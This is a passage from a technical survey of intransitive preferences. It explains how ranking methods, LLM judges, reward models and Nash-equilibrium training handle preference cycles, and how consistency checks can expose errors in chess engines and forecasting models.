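C ranks above B, although B usually beats C, because of their results against A. C is 0.6 above A and A is 2 above B, so together these comparisons put C 2.6 above B, while the direct comparison puts B 1 above C. Least squares gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one, which combines two errors, so B's score minus C's is (2 × 1 − 2.6)/3 = −0.2.

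The remainder is the same for all three comparisons, so it is a pure cycle that does not place any item above the others. The squared margins add up to 5.36, of which the scores account for 1.04 (19%) and the cycle for 4.32. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of information a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Because the scores explain so little of the total here, the ranking deserves little trust.

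With more items, HodgeRank can also split the remainder into cycles among three items and longer cycles that run around gaps in the data. If nearly all the inconsistency comes from three-item cycles among closely ranked items, the broad order may still be reliable. In an example from the same paper, food lovers disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. HodgeRank discards the cyclic part when it produces a ranking, whereas models such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) keep it.

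HodgeRank is another projection under squared distance, because the margins that some set of scores could produce form a convex set. If the true margins come from a single scale, the repair therefore always reduces the total squared error. The reduction equals the squared size of the remainder, which is 4.32 here. But the repaired order can still be worse. Suppose A is truly 0.5 above B, and B is 0.5 above C. The repair reduces the total squared error from 5.06 to 0.74, but it reverses B and C, which the judge had in the right order.

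### Deleting the cheapest comparisons

The second method treats each comparison as a weighted arrow from the winner to the loser. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and a minimum feedback arc set is one with the smallest total weight. Finding one is equivalent to finding the ranking that contradicts the smallest total weight of comparisons, because deleting the comparisons that a ranking contradicts leaves no cycle.

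| Order | Comparisons it contradicts | Total margin contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1.0 |
| A, C, B | C over A, B over C | 1.6 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 2.0 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2.6 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 3.0 |

The smallest repair deletes the weakest comparison, C over A, which leaves the order A, B, C. Reversing that comparison gives the same order. The least-squares order is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the judge's three comparisons.

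If the weights are winning margins in votes, the cheapest order is the Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with as few individual votes as possible. With log-odds as weights, as Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, explain, it is the order π that maximizes

L(π) = product of p(i over j) for every pair in which π puts i above j.

For A, B, C this product is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.35, or 0.22. For the runner-up, C, A, B, it is 0.15.

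The choice of weights can change the ranking substantially. If every comparison counts equally, the first, second and fourth orders in the table are tied. In a four-item example from Liu, Chen and Yan, the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons contradicts one of six, but that one is by far the strongest. The best weighted order instead contradicts two weak comparisons and moves the last item to first place. In similar random examples, deleting the fewest comparisons regardless of weight gave an order that was suboptimal under the weights 14.7% of the time with four items and 63.6% of the time with 32.

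Finding the order with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders. Dynamic programming, a standard exact method, avoids checking every order, but its running time grows in proportion to n × 2ⁿ for n items. Liu, Chen and Yan used it to rank 18 items in 0.44 seconds. For 63 items it would need more than 10²⁰ steps.

Developers therefore often use a fast approximation that Eades and colleagues published in 1993. It builds the order from both ends:

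1. Put any item that has no remaining losses at the front, and any item that has no remaining wins at the back.
2. If there is no such item, take the one with the largest surplus of wins over losses and put it next at the front.
3. Remove the placed item and its comparisons, then repeat.

With margins instead of wins, A has a surplus of 1.4, B of −1 and C of −0.4, so A goes first. Removing A's comparisons leaves B with no losses, so B goes second. Sorting once by the original surpluses would instead give the least-squares order, which is A, C, B.

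Liu, Chen and Yan also found a special case that is easy to solve exactly. In this case, each item has two numbers, x and y, instead of one score, and the margin between items i and j is xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. Such margins can contain cycles. Their algorithm, CloseSort, treats each item's two numbers as an arrow in the plane and adds one more arrow so that all of them, laid end to end, form a closed polygon. It then sorts the arrows by direction and lists the items counterclockwise, starting after the extra arrow. Any three items fit this form. In the example, the arrows for A, B and C can point at 90, 180 and 320 degrees. The extra arrow then points at 340 degrees, so the order is A, B, C. Larger sets usually fit only approximately.

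### What each method assumes

Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank treat C's 65% win rate against A as a measurement of how far apart the two items are on a scale, while the Kemeny formula treats it as a 65% chance that C belongs above A. The difference is clearest with many votes. If C gets 650 of 1,000 votes, we can be almost certain that most raters prefer C, but the gap between C and A on the scale is still small.

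Deletion makes more sense when the direction of a verdict is more reliable than its size. That may well be true of language models, since Ford and colleagues found that models' dollar estimates conflicted much more often than their order of preference. But deletion has no guarantee like the one for squared error, because rankings don't form a convex set. Suppose the true order is C, A, B. The judge has only one comparison wrong, B over C. The repaired order, A, B, C, has two wrong, because it keeps that mistake and reverses the correct verdict of C over A.

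Liu, Chen and Yan compared the methods on 3,600 small sets of verdicts, each from one LLM judge comparing seven systems of similar quality on five questions. About a third of the sets contained a cycle of three systems. In those, the least-squares order contradicted more weight than the best possible order did, by 4.9% of the total weight. The excess was 4.4% for Bradley–Terry and 2.8% for CloseSort. In sets without such a cycle, some simple win-counting methods did better than CloseSort.

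This test scores rankings by how well they fit the judge's own verdicts, the same criterion that Kemeny ranking optimizes, so it can't show which method comes closest to human opinion. The judges graded each response separately, so their verdicts on any one question were transitive. The cycles arose only when the researchers pooled five questions, as in Condorcet's paradox, and averaging the grades would have avoided them.

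In a simulation in the same paper, smoothing the votes before choosing an order usually came closer to the known truth than finding the exact Kemeny order for the observed votes. The simulation used 5,120 sets of 14 items whose true margins had the two-number form. Smoothing the simulated votes to fit that form gave a better result in 69% of cases with four votes per pair and 86% with 64, because the exact method fits the noise in the votes as well as the signal. However, the comparison favours smoothing, since the simulated truth had exactly the form that smoothing assumes.

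### A round-robin of language models

Xu and colleagues tested score fitting on 20 language models. The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks models by how often they beat one fixed opponent, GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues instead had the judge compare every pair of models, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, counting the judge's probabilities as fractional wins. They compared both rankings with the style-adjusted version of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes.

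With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the Spearman rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Another measure, Kendall's correlation, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. It depends on how many of the 190 pairs of models the two rankings put in opposite orders, so one can convert it into a count:

| Method | Pairs that differ from the human ranking, without length correction | With length correction |
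|---|---|---|
| One fixed opponent | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin with Bradley–Terry | 30 | 13 |

The tournament fixed four or five pairs, and the length correction fixed 17 or 18. Removing cycles would not have corrected the bias towards long answers, because that bias is transitive.

The tournament improved agreement with people, but probably not by resolving cycles, since the averaged verdicts contained none. It used ten times as many pairings, so a model's rank no longer depended on its results against one opponent.

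A full tournament pairs a new model with every model already on the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues propose a schedule with fewer pairings, called SWIM, which works like a binary search. After each pairing, SWIM updates the Bradley–Terry scores and picks a next opponent whose score is close to the new model's estimated level. For a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes five pairings instead of about 20. The resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those from the full tournament. A binary search assumes that a model that loses to a middling opponent would also lose to the strong ones, so SWIM would be riskier if the average results contained cycles.

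### Pooling judges before removing cycles

One can also combine several judges' verdicts first and delete only the cycles that remain. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called preference graph ensemble and denoise, or GED. GED adds up the judges' verdicts on each pair, uses the approximation by Eades and colleagues to remove the remaining cycles, and ranks each response by how many others one can reach from it along the arrows that are left.

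They prove that this recovers the true preferences with high probability if there are enough judges, each judge is wrong about a given pair less than half the time, and the errors are independent. But for ten responses with a complete true order and judges who are wrong 30% of the time, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success only with about 375 judges. With that many independent judges, simple majorities would almost certainly contain no cycles anyway. The experiments used three or four judges, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experimental results.

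In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the best one. Four of the five benchmarks have checkable answers, such as programs that must pass tests.

| Method of choosing an answer | HumanEval (programs) | MATH | GSM8k (arithmetic) | GAIA (assistant tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes from the three judges | 66.2% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 11.7% |
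| Pooled verdicts, cycles kept | 69.3% | 74.3% | 87.2% | 12.7% |
| Pooled verdicts, cycles removed | 70.7% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 13.3% |

This is some of the best evidence that removing cycles can improve accuracy as well as consistency. The gains over keeping the cycles are only 0.7 to 1.5 points, which on HumanEval's 164 problems amounts to two or three more correct programs. But scores also rose on all five benchmarks when Hu and colleagues used each of four judges alone and removed the cycles from its verdicts. The largest gain was on HumanEval with Qwen2-72B as the judge, from 61.0% to 68.9%.

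Part of the improvement may come from the final ranking step. Every response in a cycle can reach every other, so counting reachable responses leaves them tied until the cycle is removed. Many cycles would also be harmless in this test, because several of the ten programs may be correct and it doesn't matter which correct one the judges choose.

The method's other results are weaker evidence of accuracy. Hu and colleagues also ranked 30 language models, and removing cycles raised the average rank correlation with the AlpacaEval leaderboard from 70.7% to 72.5%. That leaderboard comes from an LLM judge, so the correlation measures agreement between judges. When they used the method to choose training examples for Llama-2-7B, a reward model gave the trained model an average score of 67.2, compared with 66.7 when they chose the longest response each time.

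### Cleaning the data used to train a judge

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, removed cycles from the data used to train a judge. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare responses from 14 models to the AlpacaEval questions, showing each pair in both orders. For each question, their method works as follows:

1. Find every group of responses in which a chain of preferences leads from each response to every other and back.
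2. Within each group, rank the responses by their number of wins, and treat equal numbers as ties.
3. Keep only the verdicts that agree with the resulting order.

About 80% of the verdicts remained. The filter can delete many more verdicts than a minimum feedback arc set contains. In a cycle of three responses with no other comparisons, each response has one win, so the filter treats all three as tied and discards all three verdicts.

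The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on all the data and another on the filtered data, and tested both on responses from seven other models. Filtering reduced the share of responses involved in a cycle from 64.3% to 50.5%. These percentages are high partly because they count responses instead of cyclic triples. Agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and the rank correlation with them by 0.01. AlpacaEval has about 2,500 human-labelled comparisons, so a gain of 0.6 points across all of them would be about 15 verdicts.

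Filtering may have had little effect on agreement because the errors that matter most, such as a consistent preference for long or confident answers, don't form cycles, so the filter doesn't remove them.

### Removing cycles during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes several responses to a prompt, an LLM judge compares them, and training makes the winning responses more likely. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Taming the Judge*) removes cycles from the judge's verdicts before calculating the rewards. For each prompt, it orders the responses with the Eades approximation and deletes the verdicts that contradict that order. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

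The argument for this method is that wrong verdicts take part in more cycles than correct ones. Suppose there is a true order and the judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. If the judge wrongly ranks a bad response above a much better one, each response that truly lies between them forms a cycle with the pair when the judge compares it correctly with both, which happens with probability p². A correct verdict forms a cycle with a given third response only if at least one of the other two verdicts is wrong, and the probability of that cycle is at most p(1 − p). When p is 0.8, the probability is 0.64 for the wrong verdict and at most 0.16 for the correct one.

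In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and p between 0.7 and 0.9, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the method can't find every error. If the true order is A, B, C and the judge's only mistake is to prefer C to B, the verdicts give the order A, C, B with no cycle. Such mistakes between neighbouring responses often go undetected. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete valid preferences when the cycles are genuine.

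They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with five runs for each method, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4.1 acted as the judge. This experiment compared both families of repair:

| Treatment of the judge's verdicts | Overall score | Code | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates, cycles kept | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 58.8 |
| Conflicting verdicts removed at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 49.8 | 46.6 | 58.4 |
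| Conflicting verdicts reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 57.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 58.4 |
| Eades approximation, contradictory verdicts deleted | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 53.2 | 47.2 | 58.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs. Deletion beat HodgeRank by 0.4 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Its lead of 1.3 points over plain win rates is about two standard errors, so it is uncertain too. Nearly all of that lead came from code, where a single scale of quality is most plausible, while deletion scored slightly lower on writing. In a separate experiment, deletion beat win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of four judging prompts, which makes a small real benefit more likely. But another language model gave all these scores, so they don't establish that people would prefer the new responses.

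The results for the four prompts also show that choosing a judge for its consistency can mean choosing a less accurate one. With the prompt that produced the fewest cycles, 2.3% of groups of four responses contained a cycle, and the judge identified the response labelled as better 76.8% of the time. With the prompt that produced the most cycles, the figures were 6.7% and 85.7%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

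### Correcting labels with outside evidence

The verdicts in a cycle can't all fit one ranking, but the cycle alone doesn't show which of them to change. The methods above decide this using other verdicts from the same judges. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also used human labels to clean a collection of 40 million preference pairs for training reward models.

They compared each label with the prediction of an existing reward model. This exposes cycles indirectly, because at least one label in any cycle must disagree with the reward model's scores. They kept a label without further checks if it matched the reward model's prediction. Otherwise, a group of language models judged the pair again, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. A second reward model, trained only on labels that people had verified, provided another check. In the end, 26 million pairs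 remained.

An early experiment compared human and automatic filtering of the added data. Filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Among human annotators, those who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2.

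Reversing labels worked better for Liu, Zeng and colleagues than in the reinforcement learning experiment. They took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. Their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 across seven benchmarks, which include human preferences and questions with checkable answers. Reversal probably worked better because they had evidence from outside the comparisons, much of it from people, that the original labels were wrong.

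## Preference models that represent cycles instead of removing them

Every method in the previous section discards some of the raters' judgments. That makes sense when a cycle comes from mistakes, as it must when a judge compares cities by population. But some cycles come from accurate answers to a question that has no single best answer, and a developer who deletes one of those comparisons loses correct information about the raters.

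### Cycles that contain no mistakes

Condorcet's paradox is the classic case. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a version in which three people score three responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second rater | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Third rater | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the same cycle as in the earlier example. Whichever response a developer chooses, two of the three raters would prefer the same alternative.

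One person can also produce a cycle by applying three criteria. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proposes a model in which each item has several qualities and wins a comparison if it is better on most of them after random noise is added. Someone who compares flats this way by rent, size and location could have cyclic preferences without misjudging any of the three.

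Cycles can arise even when everyone agrees on a single scale. Munos and colleagues reuse the nine numbers in the table as the quality scores of nine possible responses. Three policies, which are rules for choosing a response at random, each draw from one column. The first produces a response of quality 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first policy wins five of the nine possible match-ups with the second, so the first beats the second with probability 5/9. The second beats the third with the same probability, and the third beats the first with the same probability.

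All three policies have an average quality of 5. The averages differ in Efron's dice, a similar example that Makhijani and Ugander cite. One die has a 3 on every face, and another has two 6s and four 2s. The first die beats the second two-thirds of the time, although the second has the higher average, 3.33. A leaderboard that counts wins can therefore favour a model whose responses are worse on average.

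### What a single score cannot represent

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, the highest-scored response in it loses to another response in the cycle, so the scores must be wrong about that pair. If there is no cycle and no tie, the responses can be ordered so that each beats all the later ones, and given decreasing scores in that order. Those scores predict the winner of every comparison correctly. The Bradley–Terry formula also requires scores to match the size of each majority, which these may not do.

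They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided that at least three raters form their rankings by the following random process. Each response has a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, and the chance of picking a response next is proportional to its weight.

A calculation shows why this happens when all the weights are equal. With three raters and three responses, the probability of a cycle is 1/18. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the rankings within these groups are independent of one another. The probability that at least one group has a cycle is therefore 1 − (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 99.7%.

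This result is weaker evidence against reward models than it sounds. Under this random process, the probability that a rater puts one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so if the weights differ, a large enough panel would almost certainly have transitive majorities for any fixed list of responses. The cycles come from asking a few raters about many responses. The three-rater example in the table is a better argument, because a panel of three million people with the same mix of opinions would have the same cycle.

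### Comparing responses as arrows

The simplest pairwise preference model puts both responses in one prompt and asks a language model which is better. The answer may depend on the order of the responses, and comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a general preference model, which reads each response once, turns it into an embedding, and calculates the preferences from the embeddings.

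In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

This is the same form that CloseSort uses. It is skew-symmetric, so swapping i and j only reverses the sign, and the order of the responses can't matter. If every y equals 1, the formula becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The two numbers can also describe an arrow in the plane. If three arrows of length 1 point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each about 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87). Larger versions sum several of these terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough terms can reproduce any table of log-odds.

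The model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in four sets of three-way cycles, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. No single ranking can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a reward model could not have scored above 66.7%.

However, no rater had expressed these cycles. Zhang and colleagues constructed them from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for three responses in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on a second, and C beat A on a third, and recorded these as three preferences. They also give a few examples of cycles that they say occur without a change of criterion, but these can't establish how common such cycles are. The test used responses from the training data in new pairings, so it shows that the model can store a cycle but doesn't show whether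 it can predict one among new responses.

The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can pick the better of two responses, rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every RewardBench comparison right, so the gain probably has little to do with cycles.

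Zhang and colleagues then used the model to train a chatbot. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than that of a chatbot trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But its responses were also longer, and after a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) identifies a theoretical weakness in the general preference model. The model mixes the overall ranking and the cycles together, so it can't guarantee a dominant response, one that beats all the others.

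When each response is represented by an arrow, it beats only those whose arrows lie within the next half-turn counterclockwise. If three responses point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, no half-turn contains all three, so no fourth response can beat them all. Yet raters might well disagree about three mediocre answers and all prefer an excellent fourth. With more terms, the formula can represent this case, but it still doesn't keep the fourth response's general quality separate from the cycle among the others.

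*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes an alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives each response a scalar reward for the ranking and a vector for the cyclic part. A high enough reward can then make the fourth response beat the other three without changing the cycle among them. HodgeRank similarly separates preferences into a ranking and a cyclic part.

In tests on synthetic data that mixed rankings with cycles, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the general preference model. It also did better than both earlier kinds of model on RewardBench 2, for example by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter base model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasizes gains on the benchmark's questions about ties, which are different from cycles. Chatbots trained with the hybrid also scored higher than earlier ones, but their training method was new too, so these scores don't isolate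 the value of the cyclic part.

All such models are harder to fit than Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, which measures how well the scores explain the data, is concave, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that gives each item a list of numbers can both have a concave log-likelihood and represent cycles.

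To see why, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability above one half. The winners are A, B and C, and the losers are B, C and A, so the average of the winners' numbers equals the average of the losers' numbers. Comparing the two averages is therefore the same as comparing an item with itself, which gives a probability of exactly one half. But if the log-likelihood were concave, that probability would be at least the geometric mean of the three original probabilities, which is above one half.

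### Training when there is no best response

A pairwise preference model can represent a cycle, but a developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do about it. Munos and colleagues propose looking for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution in Nash learning from human feedback is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three raters in the table, this policy produces each response a third of the time.

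When three responses form an uneven cycle, each one's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin above 50% in the comparison between the other two. In the previous section's example, A beat B 88% of the time, B beat C 73% of the time and C beat A 65% of the time. The equilibrium probabilities are 31% for A, 19% for B and 50% for C. Both repair methods ranked A first, but C has the highest probability in the equilibrium because it is the only response that beats A.

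This policy wins exactly half its comparisons with each response. Always giving A would win 62% of the time against an opponent that chose B or C at random, but only 35% of the time against one that always chose C. The equilibrium is therefore a cautious choice, and it makes less sense if users compare the answer with a typical alternative instead of the one most likely to beat it. The 50% win rate also applies only before the policy draws a response. If it draws A, for example, most raters would prefer C.

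One advantage of the equilibrium is stability. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of raters of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group changes which response has the highest reward, so a chatbot that maximized reward would switch from always giving one response to always giving another. The equilibrium probabilities of the responses would hardly change.

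Liu, Long and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can also preserve minority preferences. They prove that it mixes responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. Under their random process with three raters, the probability that one response does beat all the others falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. But when there is such a response, the policy always gives it, so minority preferences are not preserved. This happens, for example, if 51% of raters have the same favourite. The difference from reward models is also smaller in practice, because developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving far from its starting point, which preserves some variety under either method.

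Finding the equilibrium is difficult because a model that trains against its own latest version can go round in circles, as a player of rock, paper, scissors would by always countering the opponent's last move. In many standard methods only the average of all past versions settles down, and storing that many language models is impractical. Munos and colleagues propose a method called Nash-MD:

1. The current model writes a response to a prompt.
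2. An opponent, made by blending the current model with the starting model, writes another.
3. A pairwise preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins.
4. Training makes the first response more likely if that probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If the policy is stored as a table of probabilities, its latest version provably approaches the equilibrium of the game with this penalty. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/T. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

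Munos and colleagues tried the method on summaries of online posts, with another language model as the judge. The best version beat a conventionally trained model 59.8% of the time, while a version whose opponent stayed closer to the starting model beat it only 28.4% of the time. They say the experiment does not show that their approach is superior, partly because the conventional model learned from a separate reward model. The best version also beat each of the other 13 models tested, so there was a clear winner and the results provide little evidence about how the method handles cycles.

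### Several orderings inside one language model

Chawla and colleagues explain cycles in language models' choices by treating each model as a group of voters. A language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, so it may use one ranking on some occasions and another on others. Their mixture model allows up to five Bradley–Terry orderings:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))].

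Here πₖ is the share of choices that use ordering k, and θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering. The model treats a choice as a coin flip with probability αₖ, because language models sometimes refuse to choose or say that they are picking at random.

The researchers summarize the results with an effective number of orderings, which gives more weight to common orderings than to rare ones. Two equally common orderings give a value of 2. Human choices in the self-driving car dilemmas had three orderings with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, giving an effective number of 2.57. The table lists the values for the language models, with asterisks where the fit did not converge properly.

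| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

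The most persuasive result comes from human judgments in the car dilemmas. The most common ordering favors children and pregnant women, and the second most common favors doctors and executives. Both are recognizable moral views, but a single average ranking would hide the second. Gemma 4 31B has only one ordering, which resembles the most common human one (rank correlation 0.68).

Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions for pairs of items they had left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. OLMo had nearly five orderings for city populations, so a high number of orderings doesn't guarantee better predictions.

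The estimated numbers of orderings are uncertain. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. DeepSeek's 4.89 for the car dilemmas is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher, or the preference model could be fitting extra orderings to some other kind of inconsistency.

The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. OLMo has a single ordering for half-lives, yet in the test that rejects a single noisy scale, the shortfalls for half-lives were about 7.7 percentage points larger than such a scale would predict. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, no mixture of rankings could fit most of the models' choices between moral principles.

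### Telling preferences from bias and noise

One objection to all these models is that developers should remove position bias and noise, not model them. A preference for whichever response comes first gives no information about the responses. If training treats it as a real preference, the chatbot will sometimes give worse answers. If A is the best response in the three-way example and the judge prefers C to A only because of a bias, the equilibrium policy would give A only 31% of the time.

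The first check is to show each pair in both orders and combine the results, because a judge that favors whichever item comes first can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge's true scores, in log-odds, are 0 for X, 0.8 for Y and 1.6 for Z, and the judge adds 1 to the item shown first. If X is always shown before Y and Z, and Y before Z, then X beats Y by 0.2, Y beats Z by 0.2, and Z beats X by 0.6. These verdicts form a cycle even though the judge's underlying preferences are transitive. Averaging the win rates from both orders restores the correct ranking.

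As one check, Chawla and colleagues analysed each order separately, but that can't rule out this kind of position bias. Their main analysis is better evidence because it used both orders equally often. A position bias that was equally strong for every pair could not have produced the violations in that analysis, though a bias that varied from pair to pair might have.

Noise should not recur in new data, so a developer can fit a cyclic model to some of the votes and test it on the rest. Leaving out whole prompt wordings would be a stricter test than leaving out pairs, because a quirk of one wording could not then improve the predictions. A successful prediction shows only that the pattern is systematic. DeepSeek's main ordering of 50 cities by size puts Denver 41st, and two other orderings put it third, although it is the 19th largest city in the United States. A model that includes all three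 orderings may predict DeepSeek's choices better, but someone who wants to know which city is larger needs the error corrected.

For questions of taste or value, the best evidence about a cycle's cause would come from information other than the votes. A cycle caused by disagreement between people should disappear when the developer analyses each group of raters separately, and one caused by changing criteria should disappear when raters judge by one criterion at a time. For language models, Chawla and colleagues suggest checking whether the written reasoning or internal activity differs between the orderings. If splitting the judgments by group or criterion removes the cycle, a separate reward model for each group or criterion can represent the preferences, and the developer can choose between the models according to who is asking and what they want.

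## Testing models by consistency when the right answer is unknown

A consistency check can expose errors even when nobody can look up the right answer, such as whether a forecast for 2040 is right or how good a chess position is when no human fully understands it. The tester only needs to know how the right answers are related. DeepSeek's orderings of US cities are an easier case, because a developer can look up where Denver ranks and see which ordering is wrong.

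Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state this generally in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*: if a set of inputs satisfies some relation P, the true answers must satisfy some relation Q. For the election forecasts, P is "the first event contains the second", and Q is "the first probability is at least as high as the second". If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation would be a real error. Looser rules might have exposed more errors, but someone would have had to check whether each violation was a real error.

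### Chess, forecasting and bail

Their main test subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays better than any human. It evaluates a position with a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues tested four rules:

- Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the evaluation if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
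- Exchanging the two sides' positions doesn't change the evaluation for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation is the same before and after it.
- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends changes the evaluation very little.

| Rule | Positions tested | Evaluation shifted by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
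| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

A shift of 0.1 equals 5 percentage points of expected score, counting a draw as half a win. The 6.1% figure is high partly because the researchers compared several versions of each board and recorded the largest difference. They also generated these boards at random, since positions without pawns are rare in master-level games. But some failures came from real games. In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After Black played it, Leela's estimate of Black's chance fell to zero.

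More computation reduced failures, but slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before evaluating a board, the number fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined boards to make the inconsistency as large as possible. On the strongest version of Leela they tested this way, the algorithm found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a deliberate search could find.

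The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. Both models are long out of date, so the failure rates below are only of historical interest. The last column is still relevant because it shows what happened when they told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
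| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Some quantities can't fall, or can't rise, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

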